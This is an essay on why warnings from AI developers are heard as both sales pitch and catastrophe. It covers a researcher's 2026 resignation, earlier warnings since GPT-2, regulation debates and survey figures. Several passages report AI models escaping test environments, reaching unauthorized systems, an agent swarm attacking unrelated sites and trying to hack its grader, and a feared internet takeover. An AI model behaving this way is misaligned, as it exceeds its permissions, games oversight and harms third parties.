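# Why AI risk warnings are heard as both hype and catastrophe

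## What an AI risk warning claims and the two ways it is heard

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and explained why in posts on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," a line that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) repeated the next day.

The denial answered a familiar suspicion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both at times described the technology they sell as a threat to humanity. Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that skeptics see such talk as a push to make the products seem all-powerful. This is the hype reading, in which listeners hear a warning as promotion because the speaker gains if people think the technology is powerful. Other listeners adopt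 the catastrophe reading and take the same words as evidence that severe harm is likely.

Coxon's posts drew both readings within days. In the subtitle of *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) gave the hype reading, promising to go behind a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic." Senator Bernie Sanders, whom Huamani quotes, gave the catastrophe reading when he said that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future. Both rely on the fact that the warning comes from people who build AI, which Sanders treats as an admission and Tenbarge as a sales pitch. Coxon's denial that the posts were a marketing stunt doesn't settle which reading is right, since anyone running such a stunt would deny it too.

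### The parts of a warning

Coxon made several claims at once, and a listener can accept one and refuse the next.

One concerns capability. Coxon wrote that AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources." Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that he feared a later generation of AI that can improve its own abilities, not that today's chatbots are about to wipe anyone out. The end point is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field.

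Coxon also told TIME, in an interview that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that things are speeding up and that "they're not under control." Researchers use the word alignment for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who is appalled by the reply, reproduces it in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. A warning is alignment-relevant when the speaker states that an AI system acts, or may come to act, against what its developers intend. Many warnings about AI, such as those about electricity bills or lost jobs, make no such claim.

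A predicted harm has a size, a date and a probability, and people tend to conflate them. Coxon warned of harm to everyone by the end of the decade, and his only indication of probability was the word "could." Hubinger put the probability above 10%, but over "the next decade," which runs to 2036. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro objects to people repeating such statements as a deadline. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030, Davila Montenegro writes, is different from predicting that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity by then, and each step needs its own argument.

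Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)," and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, wondered what could be similarly bad. The standard answer is a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, which the definition of existential risk includes alongside extinction. Benthall prefers to treat risk as *R = H × E × V*, where *H* is the probability of a hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is. He argues that the warnings set exposure at its maximum (all human lives from some near date onward) and identify the hazard only as "AI," a word he finds too imprecise for the purpose.

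The last part of the warning is the remedy, on which even people who share a view of the danger can disagree. One of Coxon's posts, which the developer and blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, said that a fix may need costly steps "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." But Coxon mainly urged fellow researchers to call for different conditions. Forlini (2026) finds this too vague, complaining in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project that anyone could shut down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but in Amodei's own plan, slowing the pace "does not mean halting model training."

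Proposing regulation as the remedy also raises suspicions of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. In the comments on Newport's essay, one reader thought the big laboratories want rules because rules keep smaller competitors out. Another replied that the cost of computing already keeps them out, so regulation would add little. A further reply argued that a start-up can buy chips on the market but would find it harder to get a specialized legal department.

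Without the claims about control, harm and remedy, Coxon's posts could run as an advertisement, with "revolutionize any field overnight" left unedited. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) reasons that a technology able to wipe out civilization can surely deal with your emails. Amodei has used the same image to describe both AI's promise and its danger. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* calls that essay an optimistic blueprint for curing diseases and ending poverty. In January 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, he presented the same country of geniuses as possibly the most serious national security threat in a century. Two listeners can understand such a sentence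 correctly and still come away with opposite impressions.

A little arithmetic shows how much the shared claim leaves open. Write the chance of extinction by this route as

P(extinction) = P(capable) × P(control fails | capable) × P(extinction | capable and control fails)

where the upright bar means "given that." Take two listeners, with invented numbers, who both put 0.9 on the first factor. One thinks control would fail with probability 0.4 and that failure would end in extinction with probability 0.3. Her answer is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11%, close to Hubinger's figure. The other puts 0.05 and 0.02 on the same two steps and arrives at 0.09%. They differ by a factor of 120, and both would tell an investor that the technology is going to be enormously powerful. (Davila Montenegro cautions that multiplying guessed probabilities misleads when the uncertainties are linked. Conditional probabilities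 take care of the links on paper, though they do nothing to supply the numbers.)

A person can also reject the advertiser's claim and keep some of the worry. Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he expects real damage from agents that run for days unsupervised with hacking tools. He compares them to horses with Gatling guns let loose in Times Square.

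### Hype and criti-hype

In ordinary speech, "hype" can mean exaggeration or salesmanship, but scholars who define it mostly mean exaggeration. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) borrows a similar definition from the scholar Placani, who describes it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance." Neither definition includes motive, so an unpaid enthusiast can produce hype, and a company can promote itself with accurate claims without producing hype. Someone who dismisses a warning as hype may mean that the claim is inflated or that the speaker is selling something, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

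Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, accused technology's critics of spreading hype themselves. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarizes it, "both needs and feeds on hype." The critic accepts a company's marketing claims about how powerful its technology is, replaces the promised benefits with threatened harms, and repeats the claims to readers. The criticism needs the hype because a weaker technology would give the critic much less to fear. It feeds the hype because readers come away believing, on the authority of someone who dislikes the technology, that it works.

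Vinsel's complaint is partly about misplaced effort. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, puts it as a contrast between "wishful worries" about a mythical technology and "actual agonies" from the real one. Its example is emotion AI, software that supposedly detects what people feel. The paper argues that fighting such software in one setting by dwelling on its powers would reinforce the manufacturers' claim that it can assess emotions, which would speed its spread into other sectors where people have no protection. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel returned to the theme in 2024, faulting academics who denounce technology's harms in public and then choose to study whatever emerging technology is in fashion, before it has hurt anybody.

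Calling a warning criti-hype does not accuse the critic of lying or of having something to sell. Calling a developer's warning hype usually does suggest self-interest, and the two charges have blurred as the term "criti-hype" has spread. On a podcast page introducing Vinsel's idea, Vice says that people claim a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something." Strictly, criti-hype fits a journalist or campaigner who repeats Coxon's claims about capability better than it fits an AI company, which produces the original promotional material.

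The charge also assumes that claims about AI's power are inflated, which can stop being true. The assumption may hold indefinitely for emotion AI, but it needs checking every year for the most advanced AI models. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) lists reasons that outsiders had begun to care about AI by September 2026, including OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and an incident in which the company's AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face. A critic who believed the industry's marketing in 2021 was more credulous than one who believes much of it now. Some opponents of the AI industry are dissatisfied with the charge for a different reason. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, worry that calling doom talk advertising or a con is not enough to understand what is going on.

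### Camps, double readings and changes of mind

Perhaps the public hears these warnings as both hype and catastrophe because it is split into two camps. Tenbarge and Sanders would be typical members, each accepting one reading and rejecting the other.

One person can hold both readings without contradiction, because the hype reading is about the speaker's interests and the catastrophe reading is about the world. Serazio allows that the risks of AI can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar stock offering, and that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising."

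People also change how they hear a warning. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took Coxon's story more or less at face value. After following up some leads, Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleged an orchestrated media campaign, though he suspected a network of activists rather than a sales department. Lambert describes a shift in the other direction, from indifference to concern, among people outside the industry during 2026.

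Evidence for one of these patterns can be worthless for another. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of adults think AI companies exaggerate for gain and 45% think AI may cause a catastrophe. The two groups could be entirely different people or exactly the same people. If both figures were 60%, they would add up to 120%, so at least 20% of adults would have to hold both views, and as many as 60% might. To measure the overlap, a pollster must ask the same respondents both questions and report how many gave each combination of answers. Measuring change is harder because the pollster has to go back to the same individuals. Two polls of fresh samples a year apart can produce identical totals even if many people switched sides in between. An experiment that gives randomly chosen people different versions of a warning can show how the wording affects them, but not how many people already hold each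 view.

### Sincerity, profit and truth

Arguments about a warning often shift between three questions: whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof will fall in this winter. He wants the job, and he may or may not believe what he says. A neighbor with nothing to sell might give the same warning out of concern, or make it up out of spite. The beams may be rotten or sound in each of these four cases, so even a roofer who lies without having inspected the roof will sometimes be right.

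The possible cases need not be equally likely. A roofer who has inspected the beams and believes what he says is a better guide to the roof's condition than one who is bluffing. Whether a speaker is sincere or stands to profit bears on whether the warning is true, but only as far as the speaker was in a position to know.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested and become his, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Forlini thinks this protects him from the charge of cashing in, but Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his employer before Anthropic. A warning may also advertise a company even if the speaker gains nothing. Both firms were preparing to sell shares to the public when he posted, and Serazio counts his alarm as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not." It is unclear whether the companies benefited,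 since Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development.

Even Goertzel, who alleges the campaign, calls Coxon's fear heartfelt, and people can coordinate publicity for something they believe. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* similarly said in 2023 that a cynic might say prophecies of AI doom kept Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the news, but that "they might actually believe it, too."

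Coxon wrote, in his most famous sentence, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. That claim is true if they do believe it, whatever the danger turns out to be. Hubinger and Marks backed him up under their own names, which is good evidence about opinion inside Anthropic but much weaker evidence about extinction. Hubinger's 10%, as paddo remarks, is "a belief, not a measurement." Observations of the systems themselves are more direct evidence about the danger. Huamani notes that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These break-outs support the claim about control, but several more steps would be needed to get from there to the death of everyone, and the break-outs are not evidence for those steps.

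## Warnings by AI developers from 2019 to 2026 and how they were received

Other people in AI companies had warned about their companies' work before Coxon did. The public record of such warnings goes back to 2019, and readers can compare the older ones with what happened afterwards.

### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed in. It declined to publish the full version, citing in its blog post "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and generate spam. It did not suggest that GPT-2 would act against its developers, so the warning was about misuse, not alignment.

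In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Newspapers described it as too dangerous to release. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work and spreading fear, and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton titled his blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but within four weeks it had set up an arm that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. A reputation for building things too powerful to publish may have helped OpenAI attract investment.

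OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far." By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published a copy. This outcome suggests that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but it is poor evidence about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI had admitted it was unsure and had called the delay an experiment, and machine-written spam did arrive in bulk a few years later, from much stronger models. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes Amodei during his years at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the work was too dangerous to release, so if this account is right, at least one person at the company meant the warning.

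### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, for at least six months. The letter, which Serazio compares with Coxon's posts, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity." Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not. Musk had registered his own AI company about two weeks earlier and could gain from a pause by the leading laboratories, while Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no such stake.

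Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do and ignored the people AI was already harming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, argued in TIME that it asked for far too little.

No laboratory observed the moratorium. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) points out that even the executives who signed did not keep to it, and suspects that it had another purpose. Amodei (2026) later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak for the extra time to have been useful, and that studying alignment on them would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

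Two months after the letter, the heads of the leading companies did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published it. The signers included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement contained no specific commitments. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that he would welcome an agency to license the most capable models. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. A company might act this way because it sincerely wanted rules against extinction but fewer rules on chatbots, or because it wanted rules that suited it.

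### Claude Mythos, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a group of organizations that included Apple, Google and Microsoft so they could repair their systems before anyone else had a comparable model. Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws.

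Anthropic gained a list of famous customers, who would pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and weeks of coverage for a product that hardly anyone could buy. The episode clearly resembled GPT-2's, but a software flaw is easier to check than a prediction about fake news. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a defended one. The security firm AISLE reported that small, cheap models recognized some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. That weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, though finding that code is much of the work.

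By November, Anthropic had built the restriction into its product line, offering one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. Charging for restricted access does not mean the danger is invented, since suppliers of hazardous chemicals also vet their customers and charge them.

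### September 2026

Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for about four months, issued his warning himself, not on behalf of a company. His post drew 142 million views within a day and a half (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *We're living in an AI twilight zone*). Colleagues then gave the warning more weight than a junior employee could. According to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), Hubinger backed it with his estimate of more than 10%, and Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also saw a meaningful risk. A top Pentagon official dismissed it all as a "doom loop."

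In Congress, both Democrats and Republicans heard the warnings as catastrophe. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first," and Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually talks about beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening." The left-wing press was divided. In The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Two days later, Richard Seymour treated the warnings as hype in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The news site Zeteo commissioned both views, running an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares the day before *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the tech critic Marx (2026).

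A few people did not accept that the warnings had to be either hype or evidence of catastrophe. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf accepted that the insiders believe what they say but denied that this gives anyone else a reason to believe it.

Amodei made his own call for a slowdown that weekend and gave two reasons. AI had been speeding up AI development since roughly the summer, and in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines. Unlike most warnings of this kind, this one includes a time frame, so evaluators should be able to test by September 2027 whether models have the capability.

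His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because the law restricts what competitors may agree on. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

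Anthropic had a lot to gain from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning, had posted two profitable quarters in a row and was telling prospective investors about a $30 trillion market. Altman and Musk nonetheless responded favorably, which is hard to explain if only the leader benefits from slowing down. The runners-up may also want a slower race.

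### The cryptography statement, December 2026

On December 5, 2026, the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, which named no algorithms and left out their methods. They wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

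A hostile reader has grounds for suspicion, because two firms that depend on investors' money announced a feat the public cannot inspect. Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that GPT-2 was dangerous, but this time a government had also examined the claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency too saw no immediate threat.

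Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to establish who owns what, fell sharply. Its holders evidently took the news as a threat, even though the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The fall does not show whether Bitcoin is vulnerable. The announcement also concerned what AI can do and what that might damage. Neither company claimed that a model had disobeyed anyone, so a listener can believe the whole announcement and still not be persuaded by Coxon.

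### What the warnings might be selling

Critics who see the warnings as a sales pitch disagree about their purpose. Some think the warnings are meant to impress investors, others to distract from present harms, and others to shape regulation in the companies' favor. These motives conflict, since a company that wants lawmakers to leave it alone has little reason to tell them that its product may kill people.

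The investor version rests on the cost of AI. Serazio argues that the spending pays off only if people adopt the technology in every part of their lives, which they will do only if they think it extraordinarily good. Marx likewise holds that predictions of disaster win press coverage and impress investors. At least one warning was itself an advertisement. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July 2026 commercial in which Anthropic promised to ask the "hard questions" about AI and implied that the technology could kill everyone.

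Such warnings work as a sales pitch, though, only if customers believe that the AI is powerful and disregard the claim that it may be hard to control. An office manager does not want software that attacks third parties without being told to. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with advertisers offering help with book clubs and eulogies. If fear sold subscriptions, advertisers would presumably use more of it. Investors may be different, because they can profit from a dangerous technology without using it themselves.

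Jacobin's essay also disputes the forecast. Seymour argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers, he writes, call a regular pattern in its output a "goal" and then mistakenly treat that label as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He may be right that the word misleads. But a faulty thermostat can still overheat a house, and the swarm in the Hugging Face incident attacked real systems whether or not it had goals. To rebut the forecast, Seymour would need to show that such patterns can't become dangerous, and his argument about the word "goal" doesn't show that.

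Kayser-Bril, writing for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, accuses AI executives of distraction and compares them to the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. AI executives, he argues, talk up future dangers instead. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In early 2023, European lawmakers were focused on discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. By September, after the two statements, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the sentence about extinction and, seconds later, praising the industry's voluntary rules.

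The timing fits his account, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the release of GPT-4 frightened people. The European Union still adopted the AI Act in 2024, although Kayser-Bril faults von der Leyen for later pushing to weaken much of it. Talk about extinction had not worked very well as a distraction. After three years of it, VandeHei and Allen wrote that the backlash had so far centered on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

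Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries also creates a problem for his argument. He observes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of catastrophe. If companies elsewhere expected to lose by admitting that their products might kill people, critics need to explain why AI companies would expect to gain. Kayser-Bril does not insist that there was a plot. He thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

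David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and still advises President Trump, has criticized the companies' motives on regulation. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that the companies are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He opposed the antitrust waiver and approval process they wanted along with such an agreement, saying that the waiver would let them "form a cartel" and that the approval process would supersede product liability, which he thinks already disciplines them. He told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

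Amodei came back in November with proposals for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, a government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to build the next one. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took the same appeals to mean that the builders don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted that verdict and added that perhaps the builders just want to block new competitors. Supporters of regulation can share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no rules are needed but doesn't want Anthropic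 and OpenAI to supply them.

Sacks has a point about antitrust, because competitors who agree to release less, and later, are doing what a cartel does, whatever their reasons. The waiting period is harder to see as a trick, because it would bind companies with frontier models, which are the ones asking for it, and wouldn't burden start-ups without such models. Audits are easier to suspect, since a large firm can spread their cost more easily. Sacks's own remedy depends on the frontier companies being able to act together without the legal waiver he would deny them. A company that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival, so its failure to slow down is weak evidence that it doesn't believe in the danger.

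Groups with a stake in the debate also promote the view that AI risk warnings are hype. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI unregulated have been amplifying the claim that the warnings are a "psyop." Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also pushing the message about AI risk.

### Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Alexander took on all three alleged motives and declared the stories built on them "clearly false."

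People with no company to promote also worry about AI. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to extinction or something similarly bad. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company.

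This is enough to refute the idea that the warnings exist only because companies profit from them. It is less clear how independent the people giving the warnings are. Hinton spent a decade at Google, and Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also appear on Alexander's list, used to work at OpenAI. (Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which suggests he wasn't trying to promote it.) Karpf objects that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew out of online discussion of reasoning and AI. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, though the objection hardly applies to 1,580 conference authors. The survey can't show why a given company published a given warning when it did.

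Alexander also argues that the leaders were giving these warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a discussion of superintelligence and human extinction in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race in which safety would suffer, and that he hoped the competing organizations could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might prevent such a race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win.

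This makes it hard to believe that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. The 2026 proposal even looks like a more detailed version of the 2017 hope. But early sincerity doesn't make a current statement disinterested. Someone can hold a belief for thirteen years and, in that time, come to run a company that benefits when he voices it. He may then choose when to speak, or what remedy to propose, with the company in mind and without noticing.

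The belief also helped create the companies. Seymour, who grants in Jacobin that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, recalls that fear of what DeepMind might build was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. People who build a dangerous technology often argue that less careful people would otherwise build it, which justifies their work only if the technology is dangerous. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that holding back may place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers," so the danger, whether or not it is real, is his company's reason to exist.

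Alexander's remaining argument is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb," and later events support it. After Coxon's posts, VandeHei and Allen found the laboratories "in full panic," afraid that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that by late October Washington had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic for the November proposals. Senators were talking about death machines, and anyone who had tried to win friendly rules by frightening people had failed to get them.

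Still, companies do make foolish plans, and a plan looks more foolish after it fails. The argument also doesn't apply to critics such as Serazio, who don't claim there was a plan.

### The filing, the valuations and the companies' conduct

Anthropic included the risk of extinction in the registration statement it made public on October 26, 2026, as it prepared to sell shares. The filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The phrase had already appeared a month earlier in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates or omits an important fact, so if such warnings were only publicity, a company might be expected to leave them out. Ortutay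 (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX's earlier filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that leaves out a danger may face a lawsuit if the danger comes about, while one that lists a remote danger risks very little. Lawyers therefore list nearly everything. A statement about what AI "could" do is also very hard to prove false. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. But the second-longest, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not generally seen as a threat to humanity.

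The filing rules out the possibility that the company is frightening the public while privately assuring its investors that there is nothing to fear, but the warning may still appeal to those investors. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. The founders also use promotional language in their letter to prospective shareholders, writing that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself."

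Valuations rose while the warnings continued. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and a year later, according to Serazio, it was considering an offering at about $1 trillion, roughly five and a half times as much. Over roughly the same period, its quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Sales growth alone is more than enough to account for the higher valuation. The warnings may have raised or lowered it, but these totals don't isolate their effect. To measure that effect, an economist would want to compare a share price just before and just after an unexpected warning. However, private companies don't have a daily share price, and the stock exchanges were closed on the day of the cryptography statement, a Saturday.

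Developers' conduct is more informative than their warnings, because some of it costs them money. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Eleven days is a long delay for a company racing its competitors. The pauses suggest that people at OpenAI take loss of control seriously enough to stop work over it. They could do so without believing that AI will cause extinction, since any manufacturer might halt production after a safety failure.

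Anthropic's record is more awkward, because it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and seven months later its chief executive called for everyone to slow down together. Both positions make sense if stopping alone achieves nothing, but they also fit a company that would prefer never to accept the losses from a pause. The only step Anthropic took by itself in September was to admit outside evaluators, which reduces its secrecy but perhaps does little to slow it down. It also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to the same Fortune report. Some of that capacity will serve customers rather than train stronger models, but a company that expected a long slowdown would hesitate to commit to so much.

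On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, whose sentence about extinction Amodei had signed in 2023, released a statement declaring that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The statement criticizes Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the dropped commitments. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They included Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, and Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will destroy anybody. People who expect a catastrophe and people who hear hype can both sign the statement because both can see that the company is building what it warns about.

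## What surveys show about fear of AI and trust in its makers

The senators and essayists who reacted to the September warnings follow AI far more closely than most adults do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a national sample of American adults and was released on September 30, 2026, three weeks after Coxon resigned. It found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Similarly, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, with 45% having none and 29% not much. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

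### Fear and distrust in the same people

Quinnipiac published these totals separately, but they are large enough to show that many people must belong to both groups. If *F* is the share of adults who are concerned and *D* the share who distrust the leaders, then

overlap ≥ *F* + *D* − 100% = 73% + 74% − 100% = 47%

So at least 47% of adults are concerned about human survival and also distrust the people running the companies, which is almost two thirds of everyone who is concerned. The overlap could be as high as 73%, and if concern and distrust were unrelated, it would be about 54%. Sampling error could shift each total by a few points, which would also shift the minimum. The calculation gives no minimum overlap for the strongest feelings, because the 38% who are very concerned and the 45% with no trust at all add up to only 83% and could be entirely different people.

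People can distrust AI leaders without thinking their warnings are hype. One person may distrust them because they have something to sell, and so hear the warnings as hype. Another may distrust them because they keep building a technology they call deadly, and a third may suspect that they know of worse dangers than they admit. For the last two, distrust makes the warnings more frightening.

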